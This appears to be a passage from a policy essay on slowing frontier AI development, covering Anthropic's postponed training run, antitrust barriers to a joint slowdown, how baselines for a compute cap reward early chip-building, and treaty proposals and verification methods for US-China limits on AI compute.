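Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published on 30 November, proposed legislation and described what Anthropic had done in the meantime. Anthropic gave up the most by postponing its next large pre-training run. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic moved the run from November to January 2027 and will delay it further if its security and safety measures are still inadequate. METR's measurements suggest that the length of task AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a six-week delay corresponds to a difference of about 27% in task length.

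Anthropic is also trying out a 14-day wait before a newly trained model that advances the frontier may help to build more capable successors. Safety research is exempt. Amodei wants a law that makes every frontier company wait 60 to 90 days.

These measures are more specific than most earlier commitments because they state an action and, for the training delay, some condition for ending it. But Anthropic judges whether that condition has been met. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* also reports that Amodei presents the measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. The outside check is less complete than he first proposed. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi welcomes the evaluators but finds that labs haven't given them full employee-like access, partly to protect their own intellectual property.

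Competitors did not visibly slow down in return. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) counts four frontier models that Google released between mid-October and 18 November. Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. That narrow gap also means that a company can't repeat such a delay many times by itself.

### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

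Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, prohibits agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. They treat a few kinds, including price-fixing and bare agreements to restrict output, as illegal "per se", meaning they don't examine the actual effects.

A joint pause is an agreement between competitors to stop developing and releasing products, so a court could treat it as a restriction on output. Good intentions might not protect the firms. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lower the quality of their work and endanger the public. The Supreme Court rejected the argument as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act.

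Felstead finds the features that make a pause work also help to prove an illegal agreement. Notices to competitors, verification and penalties for leaving are all evidence that the companies have bound themselves to each other. A company that pauses by itself faces little antitrust risk. Separate contracts between each company and a common auditor are easier to defend than a direct agreement, but one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. A company that loses an antitrust case can owe three times the damage it caused, and state attorneys general can sue even if federal officials choose not to.

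Lawyers disagree about how a court would rule on an agreement between labs to slow development. Clubic reports that David Lawrence, a former policy director of the Justice Department's antitrust division, thinks the law protects agreements that prevent a catastrophe, because they increase output overall. John Bergmayer of the campaign group Public Knowledge thinks the labs have damaged their case by talking about slowing down, when they could have agreed on safety protocols and treated delayed releases as a side effect. The law firm Holland & Knight similarly distinguishes an agreement to slow development from one to invest jointly in safety research while each company sets its own timetable. Joint research is much safer legally, but it doesn't assure any company that the others will slow down.

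### Safe harbours and government permission

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures under the rule of reason, and it makes a venture that notifies the government liable only for actual damages. These protections would help companies that wanted to run a safety laboratory together. But the Act generally excludes agreements that restrict the members' other research, as an agreement to slow down would.

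Firms also have protection when they share information about cyber threats. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* describes a 2014 policy statement in which the antitrust agencies found that properly designed sharing of this kind was unlikely to cause problems. The statement covers technical details such as signs of an attack, but not release dates or training budgets. Broader federal guidelines on collaboration between competitors might have helped, but the Biden administration withdrew them in December 2024. The Trump administration began work on a replacement in February 2026 and had not issued one by the summer, according to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*.

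AI companies have disagreed about whether they need an antitrust waiver to cooperate on safety. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* reports that Anthropic's Dario Amodei asked for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". OpenAI was already holding safety talks with Anthropic and Google, and its policy chief saw no need for a waiver. Both could be right, because the talks were apparently about safety cooperation and not about slowing development, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI, Anthropic And Google DeepMind Discuss AI Safety*. *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* (Koenig, 2026) reports that by October, AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would permit a coordinated slowdown.

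Informal encouragement from the government would not protect companies from antitrust liability. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), oil companies argued that federal officials had known about and approved their joint buying programme, and the Supreme Court held that this gave them no immunity. Companies that discussed training schedules at the regular meetings planned under the White House Accord could face the same problem.

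Formal guidance would be more useful. The Justice Department can review a proposed arrangement in advance, and Stanley Woodward, who runs its antitrust division, has offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern. But guidance does not bind private plaintiffs or the states, whereas a statutory exemption could. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have proposed a narrow exemption for sharing information about loss of control, cyber and biological threats, and attempts by Chinese companies to extract data, but it would not cover an agreement on the pace of AI development. Bloomberg reported that the proposal had become part of the annual defence bill. The Senate had not begun to debate the bill by early November, according to MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension*.

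Congress could also require the slowdown. Felstead calls this the cleanest solution, because companies that obey a law aren't conspiring with each other. A law would also bind a large firm that refuses to sign, which is why Amodei described regulation in September as the most effective method. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won both houses of Congress in November and that many voters cared about AI, but that it is unclear what the new majorities will do. Some members want to go well beyond pacing. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have a bill to ban superintelligent AI permanently, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

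### Would joint restraint protect the leaders?

Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, said that "all of my alarm bells go off" when companies ask for regulation and an antitrust exemption together. He worries that they want barriers to keep out new competitors. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the smaller AI company Cohere, likewise objects to rules that a few commercially aligned companies write under an antitrust waiver. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that when Anthropic's chief executive proposed to slow the race, the company was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public.

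The suspicion is reasonable even if Amodei is sincere. If all three firms in the example slow down equally, A keeps half the compute and benefits from a year without better models from B or C. A fourth firm might also have to satisfy safety standards written by the other three.

Amodei responds that the legislation should apply only to frontier companies, which would spare small developers most of the cost. Brivael Le Pogam, a start-up founder quoted by Freedom Bunker, replies that even rules limited to labs with large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and shut out competitors. The exemption would help companies while they are small, but they would face the same rules once they threatened the leaders.

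The kind of limit matters more. Amodei would rather block models that pass a capability threshold without matching improvements in safety than cap compute. Companies below the threshold could then narrow the gap while the leaders waited. His critics fear the opposite, but this would also bring more companies close to the dangerous level at the same time. A rule that made every company grow at the same percentage rate deserves more suspicion, because it would preserve the ranking.

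Companies can reduce the risk of collusion by sending sensitive information to an auditor rather than to each other. Mondaq also advises them to define the collaboration narrowly, keep their other decisions independent and consider whether the collaboration would exclude anyone. An agreement could go further by admitting any developer on the same terms, barring discussion of prices and customers, and expiring on a fixed date unless a public authority renews it.

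The choice of auditor will be contentious too. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that METR, the evaluator Amodei gave as an example, is partly funded by Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic. That doesn't show that METR's findings are biased, and METR published a critical investigation of the Hugging Face attack. But a company deciding whether to slow down has to trust the auditor as well as its competitors, and trusting the auditor would be easier if a public agency chose it and paid it from a levy on all the companies.

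## Choosing a baseline that does not reward early building

Parties that agree to a cap on compute will have to divide it among themselves, and how they expect to divide it can change what they build beforehand. If each party's allowance will be based on the number of chips it holds when it signs, buying chips during the talks improves its claim, so negotiations meant to limit compute would give each party a reason to add more.

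### How a proportional share rewards building

Suppose party A has 10 million chips and party B has 5 million. They expect to agree on a cap of 20 million, divided in proportion to what each holds at the time. If C is the cap, xi is a party's own holdings and xj is the other party's, its allowance is:

C × xi ÷ (xi + xj)

A would get 13.3 million and B 6.7 million. One more chip adds C × xj ÷ (xi + xj)² to the buyer's allowance:

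- For A: 20 × 5 ÷ 15² = 0.44 of a chip
- For B: 20 × 10 ÷ 15² = 0.89 of a chip

The smaller party, B, gains twice as much from each new chip, because each new chip makes every existing chip count for slightly less and A owns two thirds of the existing chips. Since the cap is fixed, A loses whatever B gains.

If B alone doubled its holdings, each party would get an allowance of 10 million. If both doubled, the allowances would go back to 13.3 and 6.7 million, and the parties would have bought 15 million chips without gaining any allowance. They would also hold 30 million chips under a cap of 20 million, so they would have to switch off a third of them. At $30,000 per H100, the price *AI Cap-and-Trade* (Bornstein and Bedi, 2026) uses, the extra chips would have cost $450 billion.

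The reward for building comes on top of whatever a chip earns in use. If permission to hold one chip is worth $10,000, B gets about $8,900 of future allowance with each chip, so it would pay $30,000 for a chip that would otherwise be worth only $21,100 to it. But if B sees only a 10% chance of a cap with this baseline, the reward shrinks to $890. In 2026 no cap was close, and customers' demand for scarce chips was enough to explain the build-up. The motive to build for a larger allowance would become stronger as talks became serious.

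### Comparing the rules

The table applies different rules to the same two parties. It assumes that A held 4 million chips and B 1 million at some past date, and that B has four times A's population.

| Rule | A's and B's allowances (millions) | Reward for building now | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holdings at signature | 13.3 and 6.7 | 0.44 of a chip for A, 0.89 for B | Penalises anyone who held back |
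| Holdings at a past date | 16 and 4 | None, if the date survives the talks | Makes an old lead permanent |
| Equal shares | 10 and 10 | None | A gets no credit for its larger industry |
| Population | 4 and 16 | None | A must switch off 6 million chips |
| Auction | Depends on the bids | None directly | The richest party can buy most of the cap |
| Tradable permits | Depends on how permits are first handed out | Same as the rule for handing them out | Rivals may refuse to trade |

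A past date is the obvious candidate because it removes the incentive to build early and takes the least from the largest holder. China would object strongly, since American export controls are one reason it holds so few chips, and a past baseline would make the resulting ratio between countries' holdings permanent. Inside a country, the same rule would give nothing to companies founded after the date, so a regulator would need to reserve some permits for newcomers. The regulator would also have to decide whether to credit a chip to its owner or to the company renting it, which matters for OpenAI and Anthropic because they own very few.

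Equal shares look fair between two powers, but they depend on who counts as a party, so a company could ask for a second share by splitting itself in two. Allocating by population has the strongest moral case if compute is mainly a source of prosperity, but A would probably never sign, and B might have no use for 16 million chips. Allocating by need has a similar appeal but rewards whoever exaggerates their needs.

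Auctions work better inside a country than between countries. A government can sell permits to its companies and spend the money on the public, but no institution has an accepted right to sell compute allowances to the United States and China. Trading has the same limitation. Companies would buy permits from each other, but a state that fears its rival's AI is unlikely to sell that rival a larger compute allowance. If the baseline is what each party holds at signature, trading also strengthens the incentive to build beforehand, because a party could sell any allowance it can't use.

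Negotiators could mix the rules. If they divided half the cap according to past holdings and half equally, A would get 13 million and B 7 million. Those allocations are very close to what holdings at signature would give, but neither party could increase its own by building early.

Some limits need no baseline. The 1974 Threshold Test Ban Treaty capped each American and Soviet underground nuclear test at 150 kilotons, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft AI treaty with commentary. A common limit on the size of a training run would also spare the parties from dividing up a total allowance, although a party could still stockpile chips in case the limit ended.

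### What the cap-and-trade paper proves

Bornstein and Bedi propose that a public body give companies free yearly permits for the power they use to run AI models for consumers. Companies could sell permits they didn't need. The scheme exempts training, because Bornstein and Bedi fear that a cap on all computation would damage research. They mainly want to reduce emissions and help small, efficient companies earn money, so the scheme would do little to slow the development of frontier AI.

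In their model, a company that performs x FLOP gets a model with a loss of x^(−k), where k measures how quickly more computation reduces the loss. It also pays a cost of a per FLOP. The company does best at:

x = (k ÷ a)^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

If permits trade at a price of b per FLOP, using one costs the company b even if it got the permit free, because it could have sold it. The best choice becomes:

x = (k ÷ (a + b))^(1 ÷ (k + 1))

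This amount is always smaller. With k = 1 and both a and b at 0.01, computation falls from 10 units to 7.1. The number of free permits doesn't appear in the formula, so extra permits don't change how much the company computes, though they do make it richer.

The proof is correct for a single year with a fixed permit price and allowance. But if the regulator issued more permits than companies wanted, the price would fall to zero and the reduction would disappear. The allowance is also not fixed in the proposed scheme. It equals the company's own recent FLOP use, multiplied by a benchmark for watts per FLOP and an adjustment factor, so a company that computes more this year gets more permits later.

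When the model covers several years, a company exactly as efficient as the benchmark would earn one future permit for every permit it used. If it valued future permits as much as present ones, the permit it earned would offset the price of the one it used, and it would go back to using 10 units. If the benchmark were 10% stricter than the company's own efficiency, the company would use about 9.5 units, a reduction of 5% instead of 29%. Bornstein and Bedi expect the benchmark to tighten as companies improve, which would help, but total permits could still grow with total use. Basing permits on a fixed past year would restore their result.

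Their permits also limit power, so a company that halves the energy it uses per FLOP can do twice as much computing with the same permits. That suits an environmental policy, but it would be a large loophole in a limit on AI capability.

### Investment before climate negotiations

Even if no formula rewards building, a party that builds before talks can get better terms, as in the earlier example of two states splitting the gain from a deal. Economists have studied this effect in climate agreements. *Regional Initiatives and the Cost of Delaying Binding Climate Change Agreements* (Beccherle and Tirole, 2010) cites an early paper by Buchholz and Konrad (1994), in which a country may choose a technology that makes cutting emissions expensive even when a better one costs no more. Other countries then expect it to cut less and have to cut more themselves. The country also starts from a stronger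 position in any later negotiation.

Beccherle and Tirole's model has two regions and two periods. In the first period, each region chooses policies that affect how costly it will be to cut emissions later, such as how many coal plants to build. In the second, the regions negotiate emissions and a payment between them. If the talks fail, each region pollutes as much as suits it. If they succeed, each gets what it would have got without a deal, plus a share of the gain from agreeing. Three effects push the regions towards dirtier choices in the first period.

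**Brinkmanship.** In climate talks, a region that has invested in dirty equipment would pollute more if the talks failed, which makes failure worse for the other side. Chips could be used the same way. Suppose A spends 1 point on chips it has no use for, and those chips would harm B by 5 points if there were no deal. A deal that switches them off is then worth 5 points more. If the two bargain as equals, A gets half of that and comes out 1.5 points ahead, while B loses 2.5. If B does the same, each ends up 1 point worse off than if neither had built. The incentive to build is stronger for a party with more bargaining power. With only a tenth of the bargaining power, A would get back half a point for the point it spent, so it would have no reason to build.

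**Effort substitution.** A weak bargainer gets little more from a deal than it would if the talks failed, so it prepares for failure. It expects to pollute a lot in that case, so it has less reason to invest in cutting pollution.

If each extra tonne of pollution does more harm than the last, a region that commits itself to high emissions increases the harm other regions do to themselves with each tonne they emit, so they cut back.

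Because of these effects, emissions after a delayed agreement are always higher than if the regions had agreed at the start. They can even be higher than if nobody had ever expected to negotiate, though this isn't the normal result. In Beccherle and Tirole's example of investment in green equipment, early investment is equally low with or without the prospect of talks, and the late agreement still reduces pollution.

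*Incomplete Contracts in Dynamic Games* (Harstad, 2010) studies countries that can negotiate limits on emissions but not on investment in clean technology. A country with plenty of wind power can cut emissions cheaply, so the others ask it to make most of the cuts. Countries foresee this and invest less before negotiations, which economists call a hold-up problem. The problem is worst for short agreements and near the end of any agreement. Harstad's companion paper, *The Dynamics of Climate Agreements*, finds that short agreements can be worse than no cooperation. He favors a long, ambitious agreement that countries renegotiate before it expires, so that it stays in force if the new talks fail.

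### What carries over to compute

Brinkmanship is the easiest to apply to AI compute. A data centre is expensive to build and fairly cheap to run, so a state that has one loses more by giving up its use than a state that never built it. Beccherle and Tirole also mention two reasons for delay that would apply to talks about chips. One is the lack of a reliable way to measure emissions, and the other is that governments wait for a friendlier government to take office on the other side.

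Raising a rival's costs probably has opposite effects on emissions and compute. A country that sees its neighbour polluting more may cut its own emissions to limit the damage, but one that sees its rival building compute is more likely to build as well, as in the assurance game. In the climate models, countries can also settle their differences with money, and it is unclear whether any payment would compensate a state for military inferiority.

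AI has no good equivalent of Harstad's clean technology. The nearest is a better algorithm, which lets a developer do the same work with fewer chips. A wind farm replaces pollution, but under a fixed cap on compute a better algorithm produces a more capable model, which may be more dangerous. If hold-up discouraged investment in algorithms before a treaty, people worried about AI might welcome that, but Barnett's catalogue of innovations suggests that a cap alone would probably do little to discourage it. The danger from a given amount of compute also keeps changing, because it depends on who uses it and what they have learned, whereas a tonne of carbon dioxide does the same harm whoever emits it.

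Chips also wear out or become obsolete within a few years, whereas coal plants run for decades. A party that bought chips only to improve its baseline would soon own old hardware, though it might keep the allowance. Factories are a bigger concern. The treaty commentary published by If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book on the dangers of superintelligence, points out that chip plants keep producing for many years, so a country could join a treaty, build up a supply chain and then leave. The commentary therefore suggests stricter limits on chipmaking equipment than on chips. A baseline that ignored factories would leave the longest-lasting form of build-up unrestricted.

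Beccherle and Tirole advise countries that can't agree on an ambitious climate treaty now to at least limit the sale of future emission rights in advance and the saving of unused permits by companies ("banking"). Both practices give private owners claims on future emissions, which they then lobby to keep. A government that promised companies today how much compute they could run in 2030 would create the same kind of lobby. Bornstein and Bedi's scheme allows banking, which is fairly harmless for a limit on everyday inference. But under a yearly limit on training, a company could save five years of permits and use them on one enormous run.

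### Warships and ozone

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 divided a capped total of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) among rival powers. It allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons each, Japan 315,000, and France and Italy 175,000 each. The American proposal started from existing fleets and gave partial credit for ships under construction. The United States scrapped most of its large building programme under the treaty, but the half-built ships probably helped it get parity with Britain.

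The treaty also shows how a baseline can lead to disputes over single items. Japan commissioned the battleship *Mutsu* in October 1921, a few weeks before the conference opened. The American proposal classed it as unfinished, to be scrapped. Japan refused and kept the ship, and in return the United States finished two battleships and Britain built two new ones. A compute baseline could lead to similar disputes over data centres that were nearly ready, or chips that had arrived but weren't yet running.

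The powers then shifted to building ships that the total did not cover. The Washington treaty limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns but did not limit the number of cruisers, and the powers built a new generation of them at or near the maximum size. They did not agree on cruiser totals until the London treaty of 1930. Japan, which had wanted a higher ratio from the start, gave notice in 1934 that it would leave the Washington treaty. A cap on AI chips could similarly shift spending to hardware that the definition leaves out, and a ratio that one side resents may not last.

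*What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, a talk about a proposed AI treaty, cites the Montreal Protocol of 1987 as a precedent. The protocol limited chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and it used a past baseline. Developed countries had to freeze their consumption of the main chemicals, CFCs, at 1986 levels and then reduce it. A company that produced more CFCs in 1987 could not raise its country's limit, because the base year was already over.

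Negotiators still had to make exceptions. A country could add to its baseline the output of factories under construction or contract before September 1987, if its laws had provided for them before that year. This suited the Soviet Union, whose five-year plan included new plants. Developing countries with low consumption got ten more years to comply, and their baseline was their average consumption from 1995 to 1997, subject to a ceiling per person. The later baseline gave them some reason to use more CFCs in the meantime. China's use did grow in those years, but its economy was also growing fast, so the increase is weak evidence that the baseline had this effect.

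The 1986 baseline was easier to accept because shares soon stopped mattering. The original Montreal Protocol required a 50% cut, and later amendments phased CFCs out completely, while chemical companies developed substitutes. Nobody expects the world to phase out AI chips, so a party to a compute cap would be bound by its share for as long as the cap lasted, and would fight harder over it.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

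The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 allocated chips among countries without asking them. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes its three tiers. The eighteen countries in the top tier could import advanced American chips freely. China and other countries under an American arms embargo could import practically none. All other countries were in the middle tier, with caps on imports and strict conditions for exceeding them.

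The standard quota for a middle-tier country was about 790 million units of total processing performance through 2027, or roughly 50,000 H100s. Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s per buyer each year didn't count towards it. Approved data centre companies could install more, but had to track their chips and submit a plan for keeping Chinese equipment out of their data centres and supply chains.

A middle-tier country could not raise its standard quota by buying chips first, because the quota didn't depend on how many it already had. In that respect the rule was better than a baseline of holdings at signature. But the government published the rule in January and set it to take effect on 15 May, which gave buyers four months to import chips before the limits applied. Huawei had already had ample time to stockpile high-bandwidth memory, according to Rhodium Group, because the press reported planned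 American controls on it six months before they began in December 2024.

The rule also required large American cloud companies to keep at least half of their installed compute in the United States. A company exactly at that limit could add 100,000 chips abroad only by adding 100,000 at home. Requirements like this control where compute is, but they can increase the total, and the rule set no cap on how much compute Americans could build. Rhodium Group thought the rule's ratios and quotas sometimes defied market logic and might become obsolete as AI changed.

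BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) reports that BIS formally rescinded it only in November 2026, with the remote-access rule. According to Holland & Knight, the rescission removed the worldwide licence requirement, the exemptions for favoured countries and small orders, the scheme for approved data centres, and the control on model weights. The replacement controls require licences for particular countries and customers but set no country quotas.

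The quotas never took effect, so nobody knows how countries would have behaved under them. But a government that had planned its data centres around its quota would have relied on a number that another country abandoned within four months.

### What governments could do now

The simplest step is for the United States, China or both to declare that in any future talks they will count only the chips each party held on a reference date, such as 31 December 2026. The date has to be in the past or very close, because a date a year away would start the rush it was meant to prevent. The announcement helps a little even if it is uncertain that the date will be kept. If B in the worked example thinks there is an even chance that it will be, B's reward for an extra chip falls from 0.89 to 0.44.

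A reference date chosen by one side will look self-serving. An American proposal to freeze the current ratio of about 7 to 1 would be easy to dismiss. China might also build faster to make the old figures look absurd by the time talks began. A joint announcement would be more believable and could leave the ratio open to negotiation while ruling out credit for purchases made after the reference date.

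Governments should also start recording holdings, because a past baseline is useless if nobody knows what the parties held. Members of the Montreal Protocol had to submit 1986 data, or their best estimates of it, soon after joining. A registry of chips would provide the equivalent data for compute. China would face an awkward choice between admitting to smuggled chips and giving up credit for them. Governments that disagree about allocation could still agree to keep records, because doing so doesn't commit them to a particular rule.

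Another option is to give later additions partial credit. Suppose chips bought after the reference date count for a quarter. If B alone doubles its holdings, it counts as having 6.25 million chips and gets 7.7 million of the cap. Its allowance rises by 1 million, compared with 3.3 million under full credit. A discount may be more realistic than ignoring new chips entirely, because a country that has grown for ordinary commercial reasons won't accept a baseline that ignores its new hospitals and factories. The credit could also shrink each year, so that countries never gain by waiting.

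None of these steps binds a future negotiator. A new president can drop a predecessor's reference date as easily as the Trump administration dropped the Diffusion Rule. A baseline also removes only the reward for early building that comes from the formula. If the talks fail, a party with 10 million extra chips still has them, and the other parties know that. A strong enough party can refuse to sign until the others change the baseline.

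Harstad's work suggests a partial solution. In his model, countries do better when an existing treaty stays in force after talks fail than when there is no treaty to fall back on. The United States and China could now sign a modest, long-lasting agreement that sets a reference date, requires each to record its holdings and discounts later additions, but imposes no cap. Either could still withdraw, but a negotiator who wanted credit for new chips would have to persuade the other side to change a signed text, which is harder than winning the point before anything is agreed.

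## Preparing a verifiable agreement between states

If the United States and China agreed to record their chip holdings, each would want to check the other's figures. A limit on compute would need stronger checks, because a government that holds back while its rival secretly expands may never catch up. Before states can accept one, they need to count and locate the chips, find a way to check large-scale use without exposing secrets, and agree on how to respond to violations.

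### Counting and locating the chips

Analysts know much more about who owns AI chips than about where the chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that own them, but that the large data centres it has identified hold only about 15% of the total. They think analysts could trace much of the rest, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. Epoch AI worked from public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments with customs records and intelligence agencies should do better.

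Finding hidden chips gets harder as sites get smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that existing methods can find most sites with at least 10,000 H100-equivalents if nobody is hiding them, and that detection becomes much less reliable below that size. The 10,000 threshold comes from a single open study. If a state conceals its sites, nobody can rule out clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

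New chips are much easier to track than existing ones because so few factories make them. If inspectors followed every new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre, they would have to search for hidden chips only once, at the start of the agreement. This is a good reason to start a registry before anyone agrees on a limit. If the world's stock of chips grows by a factor of 2.5 each year, chips made before the registry began will make up 40% of the stock after one year and 16% after two. The number of unrecorded chips would not fall, however, and as *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues, the danger depends on that number as well as on its share of the total.

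### Four proposals

That draft agreement, by a team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), is one of four main proposals. The oldest is *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (Miotti, 2023), a treaty drafted with Akash Wasil that would ban large training runs worldwide. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) recommends a "conditional" treaty that would pause only models that fail an official risk assessment. The newest is Plan A, from the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) from 2030 to 2040.

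| Proposal | What it limits | Who starts | Existing chips | What ends the limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Miotti's treaty | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and human-level AI at any size | Any state may sign, after national caps in the US and UK | States report amounts and locations | An international agency's evidence that it can build such AI safely |
| MIRI agreement | Training above 10^24 FLOP, and research towards superintelligence | US and China | Owners move them to monitored sites | Years of success in making AI safe, among other conditions |
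| Plan A | The pace of AI progress, while compute grows | US and China | Governments move them to licensed sites | A planned sequence that reaches superintelligence in 2040 |
| Conditional treaty | Models that public auditors find too dangerous | Must include the US and China | Sellers and cloud providers report on them | Presumably, a later finding that the risk is acceptable |

Miotti's treaty would also regulate training above 10^21 operations, which a single server with eight H100s could perform in under four days. Governments would have to run drills to show that they can stop a training run, and would meet in Geneva at least once a year to review the thresholds. But the treaty leaves most of the verification for later, since states would declare their own hardware and only promise to negotiate about outside inspectors and an international agency. The text defines a FLOP as a 32-bit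 operation, although developers mostly train with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers, so negotiators would have to rewrite that definition. A companion paper, *Taking control* (2023), proposed that the United States and Britain adopt national caps first because they were leading AI development, but an agreement that began that way today would leave out America's main competitor.

The MIRI agreement is the strictest of the four. Governments would have to approve and monitor any training run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations. Owners would have to keep any group of more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) at a monitored site. This threshold fits the training limit, since 16 H100s would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. Companies could keep running existing models. The agreement restricts research because better algorithms would otherwise force inspectors to look for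 ever smaller groups of chips. The MIRI team estimates that an American pause would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries would last perhaps a couple of years before somebody else did. The team therefore wants worldwide enforcement, possibly for decades, and admits that the political will does not exist.

Under Plan A, AI would advance quickly in the early 2030s, then stop at about the level of a human genius while researchers worked on safety, according to *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The US and Chinese governments would move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres called "whitesites", and each would send auditors to the other's. *Introducing Plan A* says this would let the United States account for at least 98.5% of China's chips. By Epoch AI's estimates for the end of 2025, the missing 1.5% would be about 27,000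 H100-equivalents, including smuggled chips. They could perform 10^24 operations in 26 hours, so a gap of this size would be too large to enforce the MIRI limit. Rodriguez and Cox explain in their summary that Plan A can tolerate the gap because a secret project on smuggled chips could not keep pace with the monitored projects.

The conditional treaty would let national AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test advanced models, set the compute threshold and examine models above it during development. If an institute found a model's risk unacceptable, the government would have to pause that model. This would interfere with ordinary AI development much less than a ban. But Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that tests can't certify a model as safe. Each country's institute would also probably have the closest access to its own companies' models, so China would have to trust an American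 official's opinion of an American model, which is harder than trusting a count of chips.

An agreement that lasts until scientists agree that AI is safe might never end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) instead proposes a fixed period, followed by conditions that a new organisation would set. States could withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. Governments would accept a fixed period more easily, but companies might stockpile chips as its end approached.

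### Why the thresholds differ

Koopmanschap and Barten collected the numbers from four 2025 proposals that specify thresholds. The proposals are the MIRI agreement; *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, by Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues; *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues; and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre. The last column of the table is an added calculation that assumes 40% utilisation.

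| Proposal | Training ban above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Hardware ban above (FLOP/s) | Hardware licence or monitoring above | Time for 10,000 H100s to reach the training ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI agreement | 10^24 (10^23 for post-training) | 10^22 | None | 16 H100s | 3 days |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 | None | None | None | 29 days |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^19 | 10^17 FLOP/s | 8 years |
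| Aguirre | 10^27 | 10^25 | 10^20 | 10^18 FLOP/s | 8 years |

The bans differ a thousandfold partly because they have different purposes. The MIRI team wants to stop frontier development now, so it chose a limit below several existing models, including DeepSeek-R1 at about 4 × 10^24 operations. It argues for caution because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because better algorithms will let a run of 10^24 operations produce a more capable model by the time any agreement begins. *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre would let developers train with a licence across a wide range below their bans. Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 operations, would need a licence under either plan but would not break the ban.

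The limits on hardware speed also restrict how much training a developer can do. At Aguirre's maximum of 10^20 operations per second, a cluster would need at least 116 days to reach 10^27 operations. At the *Narrow Path* maximum it would need more than three years, so the speed limit would usually stop a developer long before the limit on total training did. This may partly explain why Miotti could accept a ban at 10^27 in 2025 after proposing one at 10^24 in 2023.

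A lower threshold also requires much better detection. The smallest site that inspectors can reliably find from outside has about ten thousand H100s. A site of that size would take three days to exceed the MIRI limit and eight years to exceed a limit of 10^27, by which time its chips would be obsolete. Governments could therefore enforce the higher limit fairly well by watching large data centres, but to enforce the lower one, they would have to account for almost every chip. However, the higher limit would do nothing about models that are already dangerous at 10^25.

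### Checking use without exposing secrets

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know whether it is doing what its owner declared, and the owner will not want to show them its models, data or code. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six layers of verification:

- **Features in the chips** keep a record of what the chips do, for confidential analysis.
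- **Network taps** intercept the data that passes between chips and check it against the declared work.
- **Sensors** measure power use and similar signals, from which inspectors can estimate how much computing took place.
- **Whistleblower programmes** protect and reward employees who report violations.
- **Interviews** with staff may reveal inconsistencies.
- **Intelligence agencies** look for violations from outside.

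Baker and colleagues think each layer, once fully developed, could verify compliance without the others, so a weakness in one would not ruin the whole system. Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence are available soonest, but it is hard to know how well they would work against a state that controls its employees closely. Engineers could fit some taps and sensors to chips already in use, but until they have built and tested this equipment properly, a determined state could probably defeat it.

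Repeating part of a training run is one way to check a declaration while keeping the model confidential. The developer saves a copy of the model's weights at regular intervals and records which data it used in between. It gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each copy, which prevents the developer from changing the record later but reveals nothing about the model. Inspectors then pick a section of the run, and a small cluster that both governments trust repeats it. If the result matches the next saved copy, the section probably happened as declared. Inspectors also add up all the declared work and compare the total with the sensors' estimate for the whole site. Ansari considers the method plausible but still in need of research.

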